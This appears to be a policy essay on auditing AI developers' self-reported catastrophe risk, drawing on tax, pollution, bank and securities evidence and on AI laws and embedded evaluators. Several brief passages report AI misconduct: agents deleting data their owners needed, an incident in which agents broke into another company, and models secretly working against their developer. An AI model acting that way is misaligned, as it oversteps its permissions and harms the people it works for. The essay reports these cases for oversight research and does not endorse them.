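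In a Minnesota experiment, a letter from the tax authority announcing a higher probability of audit backfired with high-income taxpayers. Those who received it reported much less tax liability than those who did not (Slemrod and colleagues 2001, cited by Telle), possibly because people with good accountants expect to negotiate with the auditor and start with a low offer. An AI developer would also have good advisers, and its estimate of the probability of a catastrophe would be far more open to negotiation than an income is.

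Laboratory experiments make lies easy to detect, because the experimenter sets each participant's income. In the tax experiments that Telle reviews, a higher audit probability makes people more honest, but the effect is quite small. Laboratory participants also become more honest after an audit, although studies of real tax audits have often found no such effect. Participants who play for small sums may not behave like a company that could save $900 million.

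Audits seem to have changed the Norwegian importers' behaviour much more than the letter did, and visits more than self-audits. Telle offers an explanation for both results. A firm that expects only a warning for its first violation has no reason to obey until the agency finds one, so a letter announcing more audits does not worry it. Once the agency has found a violation, the firm knows a second could bring a real penalty. Such a firm also has a reason to stay ignorant of the rules until an official arrives. Other firms may have learned the rules from the audit.

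Some firms may have obeyed the rules more closely, but others may have learned which answers cause trouble. About four in five of the audits were self-audits, so many of the firms that looked better the following year were reporting on themselves again. The improvement remained about the same, at 13 points, after Telle allowed for the type of the later audit. That rules out a change in the mix of audits as the cause, but firms may still have become better at filling in the form.

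If AI developers respond as the importers did, a law that only announces an audit probability may have little effect until the audits begin. The authority should also be wary of giving only a warning for a first false report, since a developer could then understate its risk until someone caught it.

The Danish results are less encouraging about audits themselves. Telle reports that people who had been audited declared only about 1% more income the next year. This is probably largely because third-party reports had already made most declared income accurate, leaving little to correct. Kleven and colleagues found that audits and letters affected only income that no third party had reported.

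### Honest reports and less harm

Audits can make reports more accurate without making anyone safer, and vice versa. A factory that honestly reports a spill has still polluted the river. A risk-priced premium is meant to reduce pollution by charging the factory more when it reports a spill, but the reports can be true whether or not pollution falls. Compliance with the rules is a third measure, because some rules have little to do with the harm.

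In *The threat of regulatory environmental inspection*, a study of Norwegian factories, Telle found that the threat of an inspection had no effect on emissions. He noted that the regulator commonly put more emphasis on institutional requirements, meaning rules about how a plant organises itself, than on emissions. A plant could therefore satisfy its inspectors without polluting any less. In a related discussion paper, Telle reported that a higher probability of inspection was associated with fewer violations but higher emissions. He called this puzzling and suggested that the regulator's policy might have given firms the wrong incentives.

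More honest reporting could also explain part of the puzzle. Norwegian factories measure their own emissions and report them every year. If plants report more truthfully when they expect an inspection, their recorded emissions could rise while their real emissions stay the same or fall. It is therefore hard to tell from self-reported emissions whether inspections change how honestly plants report or how much they emit.

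The same problem arises in workplace safety. American employers keep their own injury logs and have reasons to leave some injuries out, including insurance costs and the risk of attracting inspectors. Workers may also keep quiet about an injury if they fear for their jobs. Suppose a factory has ten injuries a year and records six. After an inspection, it has nine and records eight. Its recorded injuries have risen by a third even though its true injuries have fallen by 10%.

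*Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) measured harm by comparing injuries at 409 of the workplaces that California's safety regulator had randomly chosen and inspected with injuries at 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen. According to a Department of Labor review, the study compared how injuries changed over time in each group, which removes differences that existed before the inspections.

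Levine (2012) told a House of Representatives committee that the inspected workplaces had 9% fewer injuries than the others and 26% lower workers' compensation costs. He said the researchers had found no discernible damage to the firms' sales, credit ratings or chances of survival, and no effect on employment or wages.

Concealment probably does not explain the fall in injuries. Minor injuries are the easiest to hide, so concealment would reduce the number of injuries by a larger percentage than their cost. In California, the cost fell by the larger percentage. Insurers also keep their own records of the compensation they pay, so the cost figure depends less on employers' honesty than an injury log does. However, a few expensive injuries can change the total a lot, so the 26% fall in cost is less certain than it looks.

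The inspectors looked for hazards such as unguarded machines and ordered employers to correct them, rather than checking a report of the employer's overall risk. The study is therefore good evidence that random visits can reduce harm, but much weaker evidence that a fee on self-reported risk would. An AI regulator that wanted to reduce harm directly might do better to send inspectors to look for weak safeguards than to check a developer's reported risk.

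Evidence from the nuclear industry, where the main fear is a rare disaster, is less favourable. Telle mentions a 1989 study by Feinstein that detected no reduction in violations after safety inspections at American nuclear plants. This is a reason for caution about extending the California result to AI, though one study that finds no effect does not prove that nuclear inspections are useless.

Like the Norwegian regulator, an AI authority would find it hard to judge its own success. A rise in reported risks after the first audits could mean that developers had become more honest or that their models had become more dangerous, while a fall could mean that developers had become safer or better at concealing risks. If the authority treated falling reports as proof of success, it would reward concealment, which audits are supposed to prevent.

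### When audited reports have been accurate

Wage reports are the most accurate in this evidence, partly because employers pay wages often. Frequent events give auditors many chances to check reports against the facts, and let researchers measure how honest people are. The Danish experiment included about 20,000 audits. Telle had only 114 on-site audits, so he could estimate only that self-audits found fewer violations by somewhere between 14 and 34 percentage points. The California study needed 818 workplaces to detect a 9% fall in injuries, even though workplace injuries are common.

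An authority that audited five AI developers every year would have 50 audits after a decade. If none of the audits exposed a false report, every developer might have been honest, or the auditors might have missed every lie. Tax authorities can address this problem by testing their audit methods on thousands of returns, but an authority with so few developers to audit would have to test its auditors in some other way.

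Reports also tend to be accurate when several parties have records of the same facts. Telle cites research by Dina Pomeranz on value-added tax, where seller and buyer each have a record of the sale, and recommends that environmental agencies collect comparable information from other firms in a supply chain. A toy importer's supplier and customers, for example, might know what its toys contain. Suppliers and customers of an AI developer could confirm facts about its models, such as how many people use them or how often a safeguard failed in public. These facts bear on risk, but an auditor would still have to judge what probability they imply.

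Firms have a reason to be honest if they expect to deal with the same authority again. The importers that did best the following year were those an official had visited, who had reason to expect another visit. Norwegian law also required firms to pay the agency's costs of auditing them. A similar rule for AI developers would make it easier to keep auditing once every report seemed honest.

Developers would report every year, so they too would have reason to protect their reputation with the authority. That reputation would matter less to a developer that expected its next model to put it far ahead of its rivals. Such a developer might decide that one false report was worth losing the authority's trust, especially if the audit came after it had released the model.

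## What can an auditor check when the report is a probability of catastrophe?

Tax auditors who doubt a reported salary can check it against the employer's records. No such record exists when a developer reports a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster this year. The figure is a belief about an event that probably won't happen, and two competent people with the same evidence can hold beliefs that differ tenfold. The earlier examples assumed that an auditor could sometimes show a report of 0.1% to be false when the true risk was 1%. If auditors can never do that, the catch rate is zero and no number of audits will deter a lie.

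How far this objection applies depends on what the auditor tries to test. She can check the facts behind the estimate, such as test results, past incidents and the security of the company's computers. She can check whether the filed figure is consistent with what the company's own people say and do in private. Or she can try to check whether the 0.1% figure is accurate.

### What the facts leave open

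Many of the facts behind such an estimate are as easy to audit as a factory's emissions, and some are easier. Suppose a developer states that its safeguards block 99% of requests for help with making biological weapons. An auditor can send the model 1,000 such requests. If the claim is true, about ten will get through. If 80 do, bad luck can't explain the difference, and the claim is false. The auditor can also compare the incident log with what engineers tell her, and find out how many people can copy the model.

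These facts inform the probability but don't determine it. For example, a developer might reach its 0.1% by multiplying three estimates, each 10%: the chance that a capable group tries to use the model for an attack this year, the chance that the group gets past the safeguards, and the chance that the attack then causes a disaster. If its staff privately put each of these at about 21.5%, the product would be 1%, and the premium in the running example would be $1 billion instead of $100 million. The developer can therefore understate the risk tenfold by roughly halving each estimate.

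Tests of the safeguards would determine only one of the three estimates. Suppose they confirm a 10% chance of getting past the safeguards. The developer could still report a 1% risk as 0.1% by giving 10% instead of about 32% for each of the other two estimates. Those concern the plans of terrorists and the course of epidemics, which no experiment on the model will settle.

### Ten years without a disaster

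Waiting for the outcome works for checking weather forecasts, but it takes far too long for a rare disaster. Suppose a developer reports a risk of 0.1% a year when the true risk is 1%. Its chance of ten safe years is 90.4% (0.99^10), compared with 99.0% if the report were true, so a safe decade is likely in either case.

| Years of operation | Chance of no disaster if the true risk is 0.1% | Chance of no disaster if the true risk is 1% |
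|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 90.4% |
| 50 | 95.1% | 60.5% |
| 300 | 74.1% | 4.9% |

Suppose the authority starts out thinking it equally likely that the true annual risk is 0.1% or 1%. After ten safe years, it should think the lower figure 52% likely. Pooling developers' records helps only a little. Five developers observed for ten years give 50 years of operation, and even if all five had a true risk of 1%, the chance of no disaster would be 60.5%. At that risk, it would take about 300 years of operation to be 95% sure of seeing one. Developers also replace their models every few months, so the risk would have changed long before anyone had measured it.

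A disaster would be much better evidence, because one is nearly ten times as likely over a decade at an annual risk of 1% as at 0.1%. But some honest developers with a risk of 0.1% would have one too, and the evidence would arrive after the harm. The authority also couldn't rely on punishing understatement only after a disaster. The developer saves $900 million a year by lying and would have a 1% chance each year of facing the penalty. To deter this, the penalty would have to exceed $90 billion, on top of the developer's liability for the disaster. A company that had just caused a catastrophe would be unlikely to have the money.

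### Banks that report their own risk

Banking is the nearest test of a system in which firms report their own probabilities of loss and regulators act on the reports. Regulators require a large bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies on its own account to hold capital in proportion to the risk. Capital is shareholders' money that can absorb losses, and it is expensive to raise. The bank measures the risk with its own model, which produces a figure called value-at-risk. A bank that reports a one-day value-at-risk of $50 million at the 99% level is claiming that it will lose more than $50 million on only one trading day in a hundred.

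Regulators test this claim by backtesting, which means comparing the bank's actual trading results with the figures from its model. The Basel Committee, the international committee of bank supervisors, describes the method in its technical note *Supervisory framework for the use of 'backtesting'* (1996). A day on which the loss exceeds the reported value-at-risk counts as an exception, and a bank that reports accurately should have about 2.5 exceptions in a year of 250 trading days. Supervisors still use the method, and the committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* also applies it to individual trading desks.

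Under the 1996 rules, a bank with up to four exceptions in a year was in the green zone and faced no special scrutiny. A bank with five to nine was in the yellow zone and had to prove that its model was sound. A bank with ten or more was in the red zone, and regulators could stop it from using its own model. The capital requirement was normally three times the ten-day value-at-risk. The multiplier rose with the number of exceptions in the yellow zone and was four in the red zone.

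This test works well on frequent losses. Suppose a bank's losses exceed its reported figure on 10% of days, ten times as often as it claims. If the days are independent, its chance of staying in the green zone for a year is about one in ten million. A developer that understated its risk by the same factor would have a 90% chance of going a decade without a catastrophe. Even an accurate bank has about an 11% chance of leaving the green zone in any year through bad luck, which is one reason the yellow zone leads to questions and a higher capital charge instead of an automatic finding of guilt.

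Even with this check, banks seem to have understated their risk when they had most to gain. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected the value-at-risk figures and exceptions of 16 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe from 2002 to 2013. The banks averaged 0.54 exceptions per quarter, slightly fewer than the 0.63 expected if their reports were accurate, but the rate varied widely over time. It was 0.09 per quarter before 2007, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards.

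A sudden crisis could produce such a swing without any dishonesty. To separate the two explanations, Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. A bank whose capital was one standard deviation lower at the start of a quarter had 1.17 more exceptions during it. Taking more risk should not have this effect, because a bank that reports the added risk honestly has a higher value-at-risk and the same number of exceptions. They estimate, under simplifying assumptions, that the bank with less capital understated its value-at-risk by about 20%. The effect was larger at banks with bigger trading businesses, and largest in the quarter after Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008.

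A bank short of capital might also have a worse model, and its honest mistakes would then look like lies. To address this, Begley and colleagues compared banks just below and just above the border of the yellow zone. Banks that already expected to be in the yellow zone had less to lose from further exceptions, but there is no obvious reason for model quality to change suddenly at the border. Near the border, banks on the yellow side averaged 2.48 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 0.50 on the green side. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the yellow group had only 24 observations and a bank with a failing model will probably go on having exceptions. The link between low capital and later exceptions was also stronger on the yellow side, which is harder to explain by bad models alone.

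The banks could apparently understate their risk without falsifying records. A modeller has to decide how much past data to use and how volatile markets will be, and many choices are defensible. Begley and colleagues found that reported value-at-risk responded less to past market volatility when a bank had little capital, which suggests that such banks leaned towards assumptions that made their risk look lower. An AI developer has at least as much freedom in choosing a defensible estimate of how often terrorists will attack.

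The penalty was also small. Suppose a bank understates its value-at-risk by 25%, and regulators respond with the highest multiplier, 4. The bank then holds 0.75 × 4 = 3 times its honest figure, the same as if it had told the truth. Leaving aside the extra scrutiny and the threat to its model, it pays nothing for the quarters in which it held too little. Begley and colleagues add that Kaplow and Shavell's theory leaves out the timing of payments. Capital saved today is worth more to a bank in trouble than the same capital next year, when it may have recovered. A developer short of cash, or trying to release a model before a rival, could reason the same way about a premium due now and a penalty due later.

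Regulators can also compare banks without waiting for losses. When several banks lend jointly to one borrower, each estimates the risk of the same loan. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, found that banks with less capital reported lower risk than other banks in the same lending group. An AI authority could give every developer the same written description of a model and its safeguards, and ask for a probability of catastrophe. A developer that gave a low figure would attract attention, although the comparison would show only that it was more optimistic than the others. A developer that recognised the test could also answer it carefully and still understate the risk in its own filing.

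### Losses frequent enough to count

Some harms from AI are common enough to treat as banks treat trading losses. Companies increasingly let AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, edit code and change databases, and some agents have deleted data their owners needed. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose to price this risk from the log of an agent's actions. Their method scores each action, mainly by whether anyone could undo it, and combines the scores with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the insurance contract to estimate the expected claim. Nobody has to state a belief about the risk, and because the rules are written down, an auditor can inspect them and replace any she disagrees with.

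The evidence so far is preliminary. On simulated customers, the method reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569, but insurers have no history of real claims to test it against. On 5,000 real logs of coding tasks, the score was a better guide than chance but not a strong one, rating 0.637 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1.

Xu and colleagues restrict the method to agents with a defined job and limited permissions, because only those produce comparable histories. They also separate ordinary losses from systemic ones, such as a faulty update that makes every customer's agent fail on the same day. An insurer can average out ordinary losses by covering more customers, but not losses that hit them all at once. Insurers therefore can't price these catastrophic losses from logs, and Xu and colleagues recommend limits on cover, reinsurance or a public backstop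 for them.

### When an opinion is a false statement

If an auditor can't show that an estimate is wrong, the authority needs some other ground for a misreporting penalty. Securities law has faced the same problem, because companies selling shares often include opinions in the documents they give investors. *Omnicare* (2015), a US Supreme Court case, concerned a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes. Before selling shares, the company had written that it believed its contracts with drug manufacturers were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from the manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued. An appeals court decided that the funds needed only to allege that the opinion was wrong.

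The Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a chief executive who believes her company's televisions have the sharpest picture on the market, when a competitor has just released a sharper model. If she says they have the sharpest picture, she misstates a fact, but if she says she believes they do, her statement is true, and the words "I believe" warn listeners that she could be mistaken.

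An opinion can still be a false statement if the speaker doesn't hold it. A developer that reports 0.1% and believes 1% has misstated a fact about its belief, and an auditor can look for evidence of that without knowing the true risk. An opinion can also include a false factual claim. If the developer says it puts the risk at 0.1% because its safeguards blocked 99% of dangerous requests, the auditor can check the 99% figure.

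The Court also held that an opinion can mislead through what it leaves out, because a reader may reasonably take it to imply something about how the speaker reached it. If a developer presented its 0.1% as the result of a risk assessment when its staff had only copied last year's number, the figure would mislead even if the chief executive sincerely believed it. But a company doesn't have to disclose every fact that points the other way. One of Omnicare's lawyers had warned that a contract carried a heightened legal risk, and the Supreme Court did not treat leaving out such a warning as enough by itself to make an opinion misleading. It sent the case back for the lower courts to decide whether Omnicare had left out something that made its opinion misleading in context.

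*Omnicare* interprets one statute, on the sale of securities, and a legislature could write a different rule for risk reports, as California has for AI. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, prohibits developers of the largest models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Large developers must publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, but neither summary has to include a probability.

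The prohibition exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. This gives the state some power to challenge accuracy, since a developer that sincerely reported a risk of one in a billion would struggle to show that this was reasonable. The reasonableness requirement would rarely help the state distinguish 0.1% from 1%, because experts disagree by more than that and a developer could find respected experts to support either figure. A court that followed the reasoning in *Omnicare* might not reach the exception, since it would not regard a sincere estimate as false merely because it was wrong.

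According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for California lawmakers, the exception was one of several late changes made to meet opponents' concerns. Another removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030. California therefore prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk, with a capped fine, but does not require audits that could detect them. The Attorney General, who alone can sue, would depend largely on employees to report violations. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of serious incidents if they report a violation to the Attorney General. It also requires developers that redact a document before publishing it to keep the full version for five years.

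### A tenfold gap and an honest disagreement

Suppose a developer reports a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, and an auditor finds an internal forecast of 1%. The developer may not have lied, because the two figures may measure different things. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 1% over ten years, so the figures are consistent if the report covers one year and the forecast covers a decade. The internal forecast might also describe the model before the company added safeguards, or include disasters too small to meet the official definition. An authority that wants to use such documents would have to define the harm, the period and the state of the safeguards precisely, and require the developer to use the same definitions internally or explain how to convert one figure into the other.

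If the definitions match, the auditor's case depends on how the company used its forecast. One analyst's pessimistic note proves little. If managers gave the 1% figure to the board, used it to set the security budget or repeated it to an insurer, they would struggle to argue that they believed 0.1%. Under the *Omnicare* reasoning, the filing would misstate the company's belief, and it would be hard to defend as a good-faith statement under SB 53. The authority could then charge the missing $900 million and the misreporting penalty without establishing the true risk. Requiring a named executive to sign the report would also help, since one person's belief is easier to prove than a company's.

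At a second developer, the staff sincerely disagree. Five forecasters estimate the yearly risk at 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.1%, 0.75% and 4%, so the median is 0.1% and the average is 1%. If the company files 0.1% and explains that this is the median, it has told the truth, and an auditor who read every email would find nothing to punish. Yet filing the median instead of the average lowers its premium by $900 million. The auditor could punish the developer only if it wrote something false about the process, for example that its experts agreed.

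Auditors can do little about this developer, but the authority can take away its choice of how to combine the estimates. It could require the developer to file all five, along with the forecasters' names and how the company chose them, and then combine the estimates itself. To set a premium equal to the expected loss, the authority should use the average. If each forecaster is equally likely to be right, the government expects to pay out 1% of $100 billion, and the one pessimist accounts for most of that. An auditor can then check how many forecasts there were and how they were combined, including whether the developer left out the 4%. A developer could still choose optimists as its forecasters, and averaging would let a single extreme forecaster greatly influence the premium.

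### Setting a price from reports like these

An authority could rely on audited facts alone, so that developers never have to state a belief. It would publish a table that converted facts such as test results, security measures and the number of users into a probability, and charge each developer accordingly. Someone would still have to decide what probability each set of facts implies. Outside experts could do this, perhaps under a truth serum. A table built on too few facts would have the same flaw as the nuclear indemnity fee, which depended only on a plant's power output. A developer might also learn to pass the listed tests without becoming much safer.

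The table would leave out what only the developer knows, so the authority could use it only as a floor and charge for the higher of the table's probability and the one the developer filed. Suppose the table gives 0.4% and the developer privately believes 1%. The developer can no longer pay just the $100 million premium for a risk of 0.1%, so the most it can save by lying falls from $900 million to $600 million. If audits always found the truth, the audit probability needed to deter the lie would fall from 18.4% to 13.0%. These audits would check only the facts that went into the table and whether the filed estimate was consistent with the company's private estimates.

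A floor also deals with a developer that honestly believes its risk is 0.1% when it is really 1%. Penalties for lying won't make this developer pay more, because it hasn't lied. Trout suspects that the most successful developers are the most likely to underestimate their risk in this way. The floor makes such developers pay for at least the risk that outsiders can see. If outsiders overestimate the risk, the floor will charge a safe developer too much, so developers would need a way to present their evidence and appeal.

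The authority could also ask for forecasts of events that happen often, as bank supervisors do. Suppose a developer predicts ten serious safeguard failures in the next quarter and has twenty. If its forecast was sound and the failures were independent, the chance of twenty or more was about 0.3%. The authority could then raise the developer's premium and require it to prove that its risk model works, as supervisors do with a bank in the yellow zone. A good record on small failures would not prove that a developer was right about disasters, which may have quite different causes. The method also gives developers a reason to record fewer failures, so auditors would need to see the original logs as well as the developer's count.

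## How likely is an audit to catch a false report by an AI developer?

Nobody has measured how often audits of AI developers catch false reports. The closest measurement from another industry comes from factories in Gujarat, India. Auditors there reported about one in eight pollution violations when the factories hired them, and perhaps four in five after an experiment changed who hired, paid and checked them. An AI auditor working under the same conditions would probably do worse, because smoke is easier to measure than the probability that an AI system will cause harm.

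An audit can expose a lie only if the developer hasn't hidden the evidence beforehand and the auditor sees it, understands it and is willing to report it. If each condition had an 80% chance of being met, the audit would succeed 41% of the time. Because the chances multiply, an auditor who sees everything but depends on the developer for next year's contract may still expose very little.

### How much the auditor can see

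*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sorts audits into four levels of assurance, by how much the auditor sees and how little she has to take on trust. Miles Brundage, the lead author, used to be OpenAI's policy chief and founded AVERI, a nonprofit that calls for independent audits. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026), AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, where Trout works. Trout is one of the paper's many co-authors, but not all of them endorse every claim in it, so his name there does not mean that he has given up on the truth serum.

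| Level of assurance | What the auditor sees | What she could detect | Estimated cost | When it might be possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | One system, tested from outside for a few weeks or months, and some internal documents | Glaring gaps between policies and documents, but no deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| Moderate | Key systems and part of their inner workings, decision records and staff interviews, over several months | Carelessness, cherry-picked test results, gaps between policy and practice | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
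| High | All models, and internal messages about safety, over several years | Most concealment, material misrepresentations, large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| Very high | Everything, continuously, with tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including quite small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

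Only the very high level is meant to withstand a company determined to deceive its auditors. At the high level, auditors still assume that their monitoring equipment works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. At the moderate level, they assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, and at the limited level they largely take its word. The dates are January 2026 estimates by Brundage and colleagues, and those for the two highest levels depend on heavy investment starting soon.

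Suppose a developer reports a risk of 0.1% while its managers work with a forecast of 1%. A limited audit would test the model and probably miss the forecast. A moderate audit would find it if it appeared in the documents the auditors sampled or if someone mentioned it in an interview. In a high-assurance audit, the auditors could read the company's safety discussions as they happened, so the developer could hide the forecast only by keeping it out of those discussions.

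The very high level might add less for this purpose than its name suggests. Many of its tools, such as chip tests, verify physical facts about what a company has trained and run. They could expose a secret model, but computing records don't show what the managers believe. The short-notice interviews and the rewards for whistleblowers would help most.

A high-assurance audit costing $5 million a year would be less than 1% of the $900 million that the developer in the running example saves by lying, so cost is not a good reason to settle for a weaker audit. The bigger obstacles are that the methods for the higher levels of assurance do not exist yet and that companies have secrets to protect.

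An accurate audit of one system can also give a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer might have a well-controlled public model and a riskier one that only its staff use, or might change its safeguards soon after the auditors leave. They therefore want auditors to examine the whole company and to count any refusal of access without a good reason against it. An authority that charged a risk-priced premium could likewise charge the top rate to any developer that withheld its records.

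### The audit that Illinois will require

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026. From January 2028, it requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 calculations. No other American state requires such audits.

The auditor must describe whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's main section. That section requires a developer to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a model. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with the same good-faith exception as in California. The Illinois audit therefore covers whether a developer is honest about its risks, which California's law leaves to the Attorney General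 and to employees who come forward.

The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, such as whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. She does not have to estimate a probability, and the developer does not have to state one. Since developers write their own frameworks, a developer with a dangerous model and a weak framework could pass the audit by following that framework faithfully.

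The auditor is entitled to all the materials she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. As written, these rules resemble a moderate level of assurance, but the depth of each audit will depend on what the auditor thinks she reasonably needs and how hard she presses for it. The developer then publishes a redacted audit report and sends the state a redacted copy. If the redactions removed the evidence of a false statement, officials might not learn enough to act on it.

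The Act also requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with specialists in the safety of advanced models. Lawmakers tightened this requirement after a Republican leader complained that the bill would let his next-door neighbour be an auditor. According to CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances*, a technology industry group still objected that private auditors would have to make highly subjective judgments.

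Qualified auditors will be scarce. *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that ordinary financial auditors may know too little about AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence. Many of the people who understand these models best have worked for the companies that make them, and some still own shares. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and that recent employees could serve as specialists with a narrow task.

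### Evaluators inside the companies

Developers have offered access that might be deeper than the Illinois audit's. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to let independent evaluators, whom people in the industry call embedded evaluators, work inside the company with access like an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such tests can miss risks. A model can do damage while the company is still using it internally, and the risk depends on the company's monitoring and habits as well as on the model. The paper argues that final tests could not have caught the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face,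 because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research does this kind of work for a living, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but its argument can be judged on its merits.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had begun receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) praised the choice of assessors but concluded that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

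The evaluators' freedom to publish is also in dispute. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not seek approval over whole reports but redacted confidential information.

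An audit of a risk report could avoid part of this dispute. To collect a misreporting penalty, the authority needs to know that the report was false, but it does not need to make the proof public. Evaluators could send the authority an unredacted finding in confidence and publish a shorter version. But their current agreements with the companies are voluntary, and no law requires the companies to allow this.

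Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators start from a developer's safety claims and try to verify or falsify each one. It concerns the risk that a model secretly works against its developer, but the approach would suit an audited risk report well. The developer would have to state its reasons as claims that an auditor could disprove if they were false, such as that its monitors cover every internal use of a model.

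### Who hires the auditor

Even an auditor with full access and great skill is no use if she prefers not to report what she finds. The Gujarat experiment tested this directly. The state required certain highly polluting factories to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, but the state licensed the auditors and could withdraw the licence of one who filed false reports.

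*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 factories, run with an environmental regulator. About half the factories, chosen at random, moved to a new audit system, and the rest stayed under the old rules. The new system assigned each factory an auditor at random, so the factory could not choose a lenient one. It paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool instead of having the factory pay them. Engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their figures proved accurate.

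Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors had reported at most 12% of the violations, and many of their false readings fell just below the limit. In the example of the developer that saves $900 million by lying, a catch rate this low would not deter the developer from lying even if the authority audited every developer every year.

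The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to pass a reading that broke the limit. If that figure applied equally to particulates, the catch rate would have risen from about 12% to about 82%. The same auditing firms reported more truthfully under the new rules than at factories that still paid them, so incompetence alone does not explain the old reports. Factories under the new rules also cut their pollution, and the worst polluters cut it most. The new rules changed several things at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed.

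The Illinois audit resembles Gujarat's old system more than its new one, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. The Act forbids the developer and the auditor to have a financial interest in each other, and it bans payments that depend on the result. These rules prevent the crudest bribes, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues make the same point about fixed fees, and their high level of assurance requires the money to come from someone other than the developer. They also note that in other industries an auditor's independence is questioned once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor whose only clients were five AI developers would get an average of 20% of its fees from each.

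Embedded evaluators can have similar conflicts of interest. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic will directly pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work.

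The conflict also affects broader proposals for private regulation of AI. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire government-licensed organisations to check how they manage risk. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) supports the bill because it would create a market for independent checks. Weil, in an essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, compares these organisations to the credit-rating agencies, which competed for business from the banks whose securities they rated and were too lenient before the 2008 financial crisis.

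Supporters of the licensing model answer that the government could withdraw the licence of a checker that was too lenient. Weil replies that this would require officials expert enough to second-guess the checkers, and that the model relies on private checkers because the government lacks such people. Evidence from Gujarat supports his doubt, since the regulator there could already withdraw licences and most of the violations still went unreported. But the experiment there also suggests that the government could pay a second outside team to repeat part of the work, which would require less expertise inside the government.

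Weil accepts that his own alternative, mandatory liability insurance, would not work for the most extreme disasters. The losses would be larger than the insurer could pay, so it would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. For those risks he would make insurers disclose their assessments and hold them liable for false ones. The Gujarat rules therefore look more useful than insurance for a premium on catastrophic risk.

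Illinois could copy these measures fairly easily, because the Act already charges large developers an annual fee to cover the cost of administering it. If legislators amended the Act, the state could use the fee to pay auditors, assign them at random and have a second team repeat part of each audit. Random assignment would help less than it did in Gujarat if only three or four organisations were qualified. It would help even less if developers barred evaluators from working for more than one of them at once, which Reuters reports they have discussed.

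Repeat audits would also give the authority its first estimate of the catch rate. Suppose two teams audit the same report separately, and the first team finds four of the eight errors that the second team finds. This suggests that the first team catches about half of the errors. The true figure is probably lower, because both teams will tend to find the easy ones. The method works for facts such as test results and incidents left out of the report. Two teams can disagree about whether a forecast was reasonable without either being negligent or corrupt.

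### Checks that the developer can see coming

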